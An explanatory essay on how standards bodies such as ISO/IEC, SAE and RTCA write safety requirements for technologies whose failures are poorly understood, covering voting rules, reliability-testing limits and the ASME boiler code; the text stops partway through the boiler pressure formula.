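# How consensus standards bodies write requirements for technologies whose failures are not yet understood

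## How consensus standards are made and what force they have

Standards committees sometimes have to write safety rules for a product, such as a large lithium battery or a machine-learning component in an aircraft, while engineers are still discovering how it can fail. A technical standard is a published document that many organisations share. It may specify the size of a screw thread, the test that a fire door must pass or the steps a company must follow to check flight software. Governments write some standards, but membership bodies write a large share. These include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, whose members are national standards organisations. SAE International, a US-based society of engineers, covers cars and aircraft. RTCA, also American, writes standards for aviation equipment.

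ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that rests on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (*standard*, 2013, in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary). A note to the entry recommends basing standards on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Few such results exist for a new technology, and a committee may have only laboratory tests and a few years of service to go on, with no record yet of the rare accidents. If it waits, firms sell the product without common rules. If it writes early, it may adopt the wrong rule, which buyers and regulators may then treat as settled.

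### What consensus means

The ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' rules for technical work, define consensus as "general agreement" in which no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. The two bodies kept partly separate rules until the first single edition of the Directives took effect on 5 October 2026, as scheduled (Rossi, 2026).

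The chair of the committee, in consultation with its secretary, judges whether consensus exists. If a member objects at a minuted meeting and will not give way, the committee's leaders first decide whether the objector represents an important part of the interests concerned. The Directives contain no fixed list of whose interests count. If not, the leaders record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal.

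An objector gets a hearing, an entry in the record and a route of appeal, but no assurance that the text is right. An engineer who has seen a battery cell fail in a way that no colleague has seen may be the best-informed person on the committee and still not amount to an important part of the interests concerned. All the parties can also agree on a text that misses a failure mode, a particular way in which a system stops doing what it should or does harm. Agreement is good evidence that the text is right when the members bring long and separate experience, but much weaker evidence when they have all learned from the same few tests.

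### Who votes

In ISO and IEC, countries vote through national bodies, each of which chooses its status in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute to meetings, while an observing member, or O-member, receives the papers and may comment. Every national body may vote on the two late drafts of a standard, whatever its status. Working groups of experts write the drafts. P-members appoint most of these experts, but the experts act "in a personal capacity", so an expert may help write a text that the appointing country later votes against. ISO and IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks expert input or agreement at home.

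Under SAE's *Aerospace Council Organization and Operating Procedures* (2015), committee members vote as individuals and do not represent their employers. The chair still sorts them by background into producers, users and a general-interest group that includes academics, regulators and laboratories, and aims to keep any one group from dominating. Consensus requires that at least half of the voting members respond to a ballot and that at least three-quarters of those who respond approve. Members who find the subject outside their expertise can waive their vote, which lowers the number of responses required. In SAE's worked example, a committee of 26 with two waivers needs twelve responses, of which nine must be approvals.

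The draft's sponsor must then try to resolve every disapproval. Any that remain go with the draft to the Aerospace Council, which holds a second ballot. If Council members still object after a repeat vote, it takes at least two disapprovals to stop publication. A member who disapproves has to give a reason and propose alternative wording. This is sensible for ordinary disputes but awkward for someone who suspects a hazard and does not yet know what rule would control it.

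RTCA sets up a special committee for each subject. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or at least two member companies can request one, according to RTCA's website. Whoever makes the request drafts the terms of reference, and a standing board, the Program Management Committee, accepts or rejects them. A special committee usually has two years for its first task. Anyone may then comment on the draft for at least 30 days, after which the special committee deals with the comments and asks the board to publish it.

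Aviation Week reported that RTCA's status as a federal advisory committee, which dated from 1976, would end. The charter expired on 29 May 2018, and RTCA (2018) announced that it would continue as an independent standards body with continuing FAA involvement. RTCA (2020) presented the change as giving it more flexibility to respond to industry requests. The FAA and the companies it regulates still sit together on RTCA's Program Management Committee. At the committee's December 2025 meeting, a Boeing member proposed a routine motion and an FAA member seconded it (RTCA 2026). Public agencies are free to leave RTCA, and the same meeting considered removing a co-chair of the airport security committee because the co-chair's agency, the Transportation Security Administration, had done so.

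### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC take a standard through up to seven stages. National bodies vote formally on the project or the text at three of them: proposal, enquiry and approval.

| Stage | Document | Who decides | What the project needs to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee | A committee decision |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members, normally in a 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, plus four or five P-members that name experts |
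| Preparatory | Working draft | The working group | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Committee draft | P-members and O-members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies, in a 12-week vote | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies, in a six-week vote | The same two thresholds |
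| Publication | International Standard | No further vote | |

In the preliminary stage, a committee can study emerging technologies that are "not yet sufficiently mature" for a project with target dates. At the proposal stage, countries must name experts, which stops projects that many countries approve but few would staff. A proposal for a new technology can also fail this requirement because only two or three countries may have anyone who understands it. A committee that can document this may ask the management board above it to let the project start with fewer participants.

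During the committee stage, the members must answer every comment. They circulate further drafts until the chair finds consensus or the committee defers or abandons the work. If the chair is unsure about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

At both enquiry and approval, at least two-thirds of voting P-members must be in favour of a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. When only P-members vote, a draft therefore needs three-quarters of them. If 14 of 20 P-members vote in favour and nobody else votes, the draft meets the first threshold but fails the second, because 30 per cent of the votes are against. If four other national bodies also vote in favour, the share against falls to 6/24, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count at either stage.

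The technical content of a draft can no longer change once it reaches the approval stage, so if a test laboratory discovers a new failure mode during the six-week vote, the committee cannot add a clause to cover it. National bodies can vote against the draft and give the discovery as their technical reason. If the draft passes anyway, the committee considers the comment at the next review. If it fails, the committee can revise it, cancel the project or publish an interim document, which needs less agreement than a full standard. ISO and IEC also cancel projects that overrun fixed time limits, so a committee cannot wait indefinitely for better knowledge.

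### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard binds nobody when it is first published. The notice on SAE's *Technical Committee Guidelines* (1998), for example, describes use of the document as "entirely voluntary", and the guidelines state that a committee's action does not commit its members' employers. A standard gains force through the way other institutions use it.

A legislature or agency can cite the standard in law. Bukowski (2003), a fire engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described how this works for buildings in *The Role of Standards In a Performance-based Building Regulatory System*. A regulation might require a fire protection system that meets a named standard, and experts maintain the technical details that lawmakers could not. In the United States a mandatory reference must name a specific edition, because an open-ended one would give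 lawmaking power to a private body. So when the committee corrects its standard, the old edition stays in force until officials adopt the new one. Bukowski also observed that the arrangement assumes officials have reviewed the standard before citing it, "which may or may not be the case". A 1998 federal circular that Bukowski quoted directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of their own, except where that would be unlawful or impractical.

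A regulator can instead accept the standard as a means of compliance. The law then states the aim, for instance that equipment must work safely under foreseeable conditions, and the standard gives a method for showing that a product meets it. *RTCA Background on Standards for Lithium Batteries* (Jenny, 2013), written for US accident investigators by RTCA's then president, describes how this happened with DO-311, the first RTCA standard for rechargeable lithium batteries on aircraft. The FAA asked for a committee, which first met in August 2006 and finished the standard in March 2008. DO-311 was only a recommendation until the FAA cited it in a technical standard order, a document that sets minimum performance for a type of aircraft part. By April 2011 the order required new models of permanently installed lithium batteries to meet the tests in the 2008 edition. Jenny called adherence to an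 RTCA standard "one means of compliance", and an applicant may generally propose another. The applicant must then persuade the regulator that the alternative is good enough, which a competitor who follows the accepted standard does not have to do.

The European Union writes a similar advantage into its product laws. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard in support of a particular law, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity. An authority that disagrees must rebut the presumption with evidence. A manufacturer can choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove conformity in some other way. The EU's AI Act relies on the same mechanism.

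Private parties also press companies to follow standards. The charter under which the FAA used RTCA as an advisory committee noted that companies relied on RTCA's recommendations in development and investment decisions, and that government purchasing rules referred to its standards (FAA, 2017). If a buyer writes a standard into a contract, departing from it is a breach, and an insurer can make cover depend on compliance. In common-law countries, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence in the company's favour, but not as conclusive evidence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio receivers, even though carrying them was not yet general practice. A company that meets a thin early standard for a new product therefore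 gets some legal protection, but cannot count on it being complete.

Bukowski argued that consensus alone does not justify using a standard as a regulation, because regulations embody public policy and need more public involvement than even the consensus process provides. This objection is strongest when a technical question is also a policy question, as when a committee decides how much unknown risk passengers or neighbours should bear.

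### Who pays and who knows

Standards bodies pay for little of the expert labour. ISO/IEC count four costs of their work: spending by national bodies, the Geneva offices (funded mainly by national dues), travel, and the experts' time. RTCA's income, according to Jenny, came from membership dues, document sales and training. Employers usually pay the experts' salaries and travel, and the bodies recruit on that basis. SAE International's *SAE Standards Return on Investment* (2024) encourages companies to see committee work as an investment in their staff, who can take visible leadership roles and "showcase your company as an industry leader". This is in tension with the rule that members act as individuals, because an engineer's sincere personal judgement may still have been formed by work on one company's products.

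Participation costs enough to affect who takes part. Schmidt (2017), of the US research organisation MITRE, interviewed more than a dozen veterans of standards work, mostly in computer security, for *Best Practices for Technical Standard Creation*. The advice was to budget for attending in person, to expect every project to overrun, and to build support for a proposal rather than relying on its technical merit. Schmidt also recommended convening a group around a draft solution rather than a problem, where possible. That favours whoever already has a solution, which for a new product will often be its manufacturer.

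Manufacturers also tend to know most about how their products fail, because they run the development tests, take back the broken units and see the near misses that never become public accidents. Boeing and the US Navy's aviation command supplied the co-chairs of RTCA's first lithium battery committee. Its list of participants had 45 entries, including the battery makers GS Yuasa, Saft and A123Systems, several aircraft manufacturers, two airlines, the FAA and the British aviation regulator. Without these firms, the committee would have had little to work from. Each firm also stood to pay for any test it helped to make stricter. The next battery committee, which began in 2011 with a Boeing chair, added unions for pilots and flight attendants, NASA and the National Fire Protection Association. Jenny's lists show who took part, but not which company disclosed what.

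Outsiders have trouble finding that out. Under SAE's 2015 rules, anyone could read but not copy a committee's minutes at the society's offices in Warrendale, Pennsylvania, during business hours. A regulator has a seat and can ask questions, and Bukowski argued that it has to, because where regulators give no clear direction, the technical community sets the performance criteria itself, usually from historical practice. A new technology has little historical practice to draw on.

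## What it means not to understand how a technology fails

When a committee has little past practice to go on, it can be ignorant of a failure in four ways. Nobody may have thought of the failure mode. The committee may have listed it without knowing its cause. After the Boeing 787 battery failures of 2013, for example, investigators knew that a cell had short-circuited internally but could not establish why. Engineers may understand how a failure happens but not how often it will happen or how much harm it will do. Or somebody outside the committee may already know about the failure, such as a manufacturer that has seen it in returned products and told no one.

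These gaps need different remedies. Wide searches and varied trials reveal unlisted failure modes, while laboratory work on failed units can find a cause. To estimate a rate, engineers need records of use as well as of failure, because forty burnt batteries in a thousand is a far higher rate than forty in ten million. If a competitor already has the missing information, the committee would do better to get the competitor to disclose it, since more testing is slow.

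Not knowing why a technology fails can also make it harder to estimate how often it will fail. If engineers do not know what makes a cell short-circuit, they cannot tell whether last year's failure rate applies to this year's cell, which may differ in the very feature that causes the short circuit.

### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from wear or chance in hardware, as when a bearing wears out or a stray particle corrupts a memory chip. Engineers can measure the rate of these failures by running a thousand copies of a part, and they can expect the next thousand to fail at about the same rate.

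A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Every copy contains the mistake from the start, so if several copies meet the same conditions, either all of them fail or none do.

Software is the clearest case. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) pointed out that a program does not wear out. It is either correct or incorrect for its specification. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. A software failure rate therefore measures how often a program receives inputs that it handles incorrectly. That rate can change when the program is used in a new country or by a new type of user, even if nobody has altered the code.

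Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave further reasons why very low failure rates are hard to estimate. A mechanical engineer can overload a part and infer that it will be safe under normal load. Software doesn't allow this inference, because specific, non-obvious combinations of events trigger its failures. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to start a new operating record afterward. The faults that remain after long debugging rarely cause errors. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. When a command and control system was tested, test time increased twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time between failures increased less than fourfold.

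Hardware can fail systematically as well. A battery pack whose layout lets one hot cell overheat its neighbours has a design fault, whatever made the first cell overheat.

### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

A car with automated driving functions can do something dangerous even when every part works as specified. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sheets of ice on the roof of a lorry ahead. The sensors may be unable to detect the ice, so the car follows too closely. Or the ice may fall, and the evasive manoeuvre the designers specified may be inadequate.

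ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448, which followed an interim version of 2019, applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to judge their surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. It excludes cyberattacks, as well as airbags and other established functions for which engineers already have trusted methods.

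ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: confirm by testing, and enlarge | Area 2: fix, restrict or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | Area 4: no harm, but no evidence either | Area 3: discover as many as possible, then estimate what remains |

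Developers find unknown scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving on varied roads. When a scenario is hazardous, they can change the system, restrict the conditions in which it operates, or have it hand control to the driver. They then test again, because a change can create new hazards. ISO 21448 also requires the manufacturer to monitor the vehicles after release, according to a summary of its clauses in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

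Developers can test known scenarios one by one but not those they have not thought of, so the stopping rule for Area 3 depends on an estimate of how often a vehicle will meet an unknown one. The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, a level of risk that it can defend as reasonable. From this it derives a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event, and it may stop testing when the vehicle meets the target. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers split an overall criterion into targets for separate classes of scenario, each with a required statistical confidence. If a manufacturer tolerated one needless emergency stop per million kilometres, it would have to drive about three million kilometres without one to claim that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

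ISO leaves the numerical targets to the manufacturer. The likelihood of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario must be "sufficiently small", according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), which counted 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. A vehicle can meet its target while many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. Meeting the target shows that these scenarios are rare on the roads, in the weather and with the software version tested, but it is much weaker evidence of how rare they are in a city with different traffic.

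Putze and colleagues found a more basic defect in ISO 21448. Several of its central terms depend on "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines, and the obvious definition would be circular. The standard also defines an acceptance criterion in terms of risk, meaning harm to people, but elsewhere applies such criteria to hazards and hazardous behaviour. Cars brake needlessly or follow too closely far more often than they injure anyone, so the stopping rule requires much less driving if the target is based on behaviour rather than injuries. German rules for autonomous vehicles, which Putze and colleagues cite, already treat compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

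### Why testing cannot close the gap

The length of test needed to support a claimed failure rate can be calculated. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a run with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that would give a run of that length only a 5 per cent chance of being free of failures. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/T. A thousand hours without failure can therefore support, at 95 per cent confidence, a claim that the system fails on average no more than once in about 333 hours.

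This bound is very useful to a committee that does not understand its technology because it covers failure modes that nobody has listed, provided that the test conditions match those of real use. However, it takes a long time to establish.

Aviation regulators commonly require that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defended the figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and an aircraft has many. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the requirement would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel. If one copy failed during those hours, the test could show only that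 the rate was below about 1.6 failures per billion hours. If engineers then repaired the fault, they would have a different system to test.

Butler and Finelli took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated the average wait to see one failure. With one unit on test, the wait would be 1.14 million years, and with 10,000 units it would be 114 years. To check whether debugging could shorten the wait, they extended the trend from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. For one program, the projected failure rate met the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

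They did identify an exception. Testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't shorten the testing this way.

The safety target for cars is less demanding, but showing that a car meets it before sale is still impractical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

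That assumes perfect performance. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. To show that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. More frequent events take fewer miles to measure. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods alongside road tests, that some uncertainty will still remain, and that regulators should plan from the outset to revise their rules as evidence arrives.

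In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) objected to the choice of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, and large commercial fleets do make such distances attainable. But most cars in a fleet of that size would belong to customers, so they and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence built up. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their use stay the same. Strigini, in the same exchange, conceded that this is normally false but defended the calculation as a best case, useful for exposing claims that rest on far too little driving.

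Simulation can speed up testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate, and whether the program that checks each result can detect a wrong one.

### Whether redundancy offers a way out

Engineers have long built reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several copies and taking a majority vote. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification. Butler and Finelli showed the appeal of this approach. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million executions, and the system fails only when at least two fail on the same execution. If their failures are independent, the system has about a three in a trillion chance of failing per execution.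 At one execution a second, it would fail about once in 100 million hours, yet the testing needed for each program would be feasible.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on average only seven times in 10,000 inputs, but they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and others found the same in later experiments.

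Different programs may fail on the same inputs partly because people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini gave another reason, which is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so one program's failure on an input is a sign that other programs may fail on it too.

*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using separate versions of a program still brings some improvement over a single version. Standards committees have difficulty deciding how much credit to give for it. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too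 low. Such experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs, but they cannot confirm it in very reliable ones.

### When prior evidence lowers the burden

The test-hours calculation leaves out what engineers already know about the system from design reviews, analyses and experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include this evidence by using it to state a degree of belief before the test, then updating that belief with the results.

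Littlewood and Strigini had already used this approach in 1993. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some period without failing should give it even odds of running that long again. They then considered an observer who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, that observer must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

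A good development method does not by itself justify confidence that a new product will meet its target. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its earlier uses, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next use an 11/12 probability of success. The remaining one in twelve chance of missing the target is far too high for a critical system. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between software products.

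Prior evidence can help when the target is more modest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recalculated Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for a developer who aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers and has some confidence, before any road test, of having succeeded. The method accepts that confidence and otherwise assumes the worst case. It assigns all the remaining probability to cars barely worse than human drivers, because failure-free miles rule those out most slowly.

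If the developer starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, it needs 69 million clean miles to become 95 per cent confident, compared with 476 million if it starts at 10 per cent. Going from 90 to 95 per cent confidence raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about two, while going from 10 to 95 per cent raises them by a factor of 171. The mileage required grows with the logarithm of that factor, and it falls below 275 million only if the prior confidence is above about 50 per cent.

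A single death can reverse this advantage. After one death, a developer with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, against 1.15 billion under a Bayesian calculation that starts with no opinion. Changing the product also makes earlier evidence count for less. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles and the developer is 99 per cent sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the developer is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million. Where updates arrive every few weeks, most of the safety claim would therefore rest on the argument that each update did no harm.

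So the burden is smaller when there is a sound basis for the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues pointed to simple safety monitors, separate from the machine-learning parts, which engineers can verify by established methods. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned small changes to a trusted design, with long use between changes. A committee facing a new technology has few records of long use, and those may lack the necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count failures without recording whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It shows that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

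Staged release is another way to use limited evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers a new aircraft type that may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, though a successful type may later make 100 million or more. The regulator does not need confidence in all of those flights at once. Strong evidence that the software has no faults, together with the test flights, may justify the first six months of service by a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet over the next six. This works only if the initial evidence is strong and somebody can stop the expansion when a failure appears.

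A system's designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support that figure with about 30,000 demands without a failure, and separate safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's defence science laboratory, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore doubted that this would be practical in every case and so expected standards to leave it out, with the risk that companies that only follow a standard would miss useful safety improvements.

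RTCA's aviation software standard, DO-178B, sets no numerical failure rate for software, because its writers concluded that no available method could support one with enough confidence. Instead, it requires more rigorous development where a failure would be worse. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini described this as replacing a proof that nobody could supply with "some other, insufficient method of certification". By 2011 some engineers were citing their argument in defence of DO-178B, since nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours anyway. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because nobody could show which development practices worked best without some estimate of failure rates. They complained that after 20 years the industry still had little hard evidence on this. It did not even collect figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later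 turned out to be false.

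## Requirements that fix the design

A committee that cannot explain why a product fails can still decide how manufacturers must build it. A prescriptive requirement fixes the design, material, dimension or permitted use, such as "make the shell from this grade of steel, at least half an inch thick" or "do not run this boiler above 25 pounds per square inch (psi)". An inspector can check the thickness or pressure with a gauge without knowing the reason for the rule.

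### Where these rules sit among others

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report by the US National Academies, sorts safety rules in two ways. A rule can require a means, such as a type of valve, or an end, such as a limit on emissions. It can also address a single cause of the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). US car safety rules are micro because they set separate requirements for lighting, braking and so on. The fuel economy rule is macro, since it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer choose weight and engine size.

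| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Show that a component passes a shock test |
| Macro | Analyse the risks and run a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

In this scheme, "micro-means" is the term for what most engineers call a prescriptive rule. The National Academies avoided the everyday labels because people use them inconsistently. For example, some professionals call management rules "performance-based", although such rules require firms to take particular actions. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) traced the Academies' study to growing interest in management rules.

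The scheme adapts work by the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop where US regulators and academics compared design standards, which specify how to comply, with performance standards, which specify a result. The participants thought of them as two ends of a spectrum. A rule that trackside plants must not become a fire hazard and a rule that they must stay three feet from the track both state a result, but the first leaves a railway a lot of discretion and the second very little. Coglianese's later work separates out management-based rules, under which a firm must study its own operations, plan how to control the risks it finds, and check that the plan works.

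Neither classification depends on how much a committee knew when it wrote the rule. If one committee required three metres between battery cabinets after burning full-size cabinets, and another required the same distance based on a guess, both rules would be micro-means.

### Three ways to write one without knowing the mechanism

The simplest way is to copy designs that have survived. A committee lists the materials and joints that have given good service and requires manufacturers to choose from the list. The foreword to ASME's *Code for Unfired Pressure Vessels*, in its 1943 edition, cites the evidence of experience as a basis for its rules. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.)

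A committee can also add a margin by requiring a part to be several times stronger than it needs to be for the calculated load. The ASME foreword mentions such a margin too, as an allowance for deterioration in service.

The third option is to forbid a use. Early Massachusetts rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi. The ASME code restricts lap seams, joints in which the edges of a boiler plate overlap, because the overlap leaves the shell slightly out of round. The plate then bends a little whenever the pressure changes and can crack where nobody sees it. According to the hobby magazine Farm Collector, careful operation does not prevent these cracks, and only notching or X-raying the seam finds them reliably. Codes for grid batteries cap stored energy and set minimum spacing, and aviation regulators limit where machine learning may be used.

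A ban or limit requires the least knowledge of the three, because it reduces people's exposure to the failure whatever its cause. It also gives up some of the product's benefits, and the committee may never learn whether it was needed.

### The boiler code

Steam boilers were among the first industrial products to kill large numbers of people for reasons their owners did not understand. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one boiler in 500 exploded in an average year. Typical working pressure rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

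Counts of boiler explosions vary. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881, reports that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, gives 198 for 1887 and adds that many more doubtless went unrecorded.

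On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document that limited pressures and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets, and the state legislature endorsed it. ASME began work on a national code in 1911. Its *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) printed the text in 114 small pages, and the code came out in spring 1915.

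Some boiler makers objected to the pressure limits in ASME's boiler code, and several railway managers wanted inspection rules different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME says all the Canadian provinces and 49 US states have since written parts of the code into law. By 2001 the code exceeded 16,000 pages.

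Boilers became far safer over the same century. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent in 2000* reports 14 deaths that year. Hartford counted 259 in 1880, when the US population was less than a fifth of its 2000 level. The two figures come from different kinds of record, and the modern one also covers pressure vessels, which hold gas or liquid under pressure but do not make steam. Even so, differences in counting are unlikely to explain a fall this large.

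It is hard to say how much the ASME code reduced explosions. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in a review published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, credits codes and standards for the reliable service of pressure vessels. But ASME's own history gives no explosion count for any year after 1914, and several things besides the code also changed.

Inspection was probably the most important. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for actuaries around 1916, describes an insurance business that spent about half its premium income inspecting customers' boilers. From 1906 to 1915 inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous. Inspections began decades before the code, since the insurer Hartford had opened in 1866.

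Many boiler defects have causes that a design rule does not cover. Of the 178,992 defects that inspectors found in 1915, 55 per cent were scale, sediment or corrosion, which build up in use however well the maker followed the drawings. Defective riveting accounted for less than 1 per cent. Fitch noted that sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of power companies, partly because sawmills maintained them poorly.

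Owners were also replacing two or three small boilers with one large one, which reduces the number of explosions even if each boiler is no safer. Fitch reported that locomotive explosions fell after federal rules on locomotive design, construction and inspection. That is some evidence that regulation worked, but it doesn't separate the effect of the design rules from that of inspection, and Fitch had only a year or two of figures.

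Congress regulated steamboat boilers much earlier, which makes them a useful comparison. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of western river traffic, found that an 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, whereas an 1838 law did not. But safety per person-mile had been improving steadily from the beginning, and the study suggests federal research on boilers may have mattered more than federal rules.

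More recent figures are consistent with the design code having worked but do not prove that it did. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), from the association of North American boiler inspectors, lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes of incidents over the previous five years. The code may have removed most of the design failures and left these, or these may always have been the larger problem, as the 1915 defects suggest. Comparing states that adopted the code early with those that adopted it late would be a better test than national totals. The code very probably helped, because a stronger shell bursts at a higher pressure, but the record does not support giving it most of the credit.

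### What a safety factor does

The main calculation in the code gives the stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler. Steam at pressure P pushes the two lengthwise halves of the boiler apart with a force of P × 2R × L, where R is the radius and L the length. Two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold the halves together, with a combined area of 2 × t × L. Dividing force by area gives a stress of P × R ÷ t.

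The wall bursts when this stress reaches the strength of the steel, S, reduced by the joint efficiency, E, which is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. Dividing the bursting pressure by a safety factor, F, gives the allowed pressure:

P = S × t × E ÷ (R × F)

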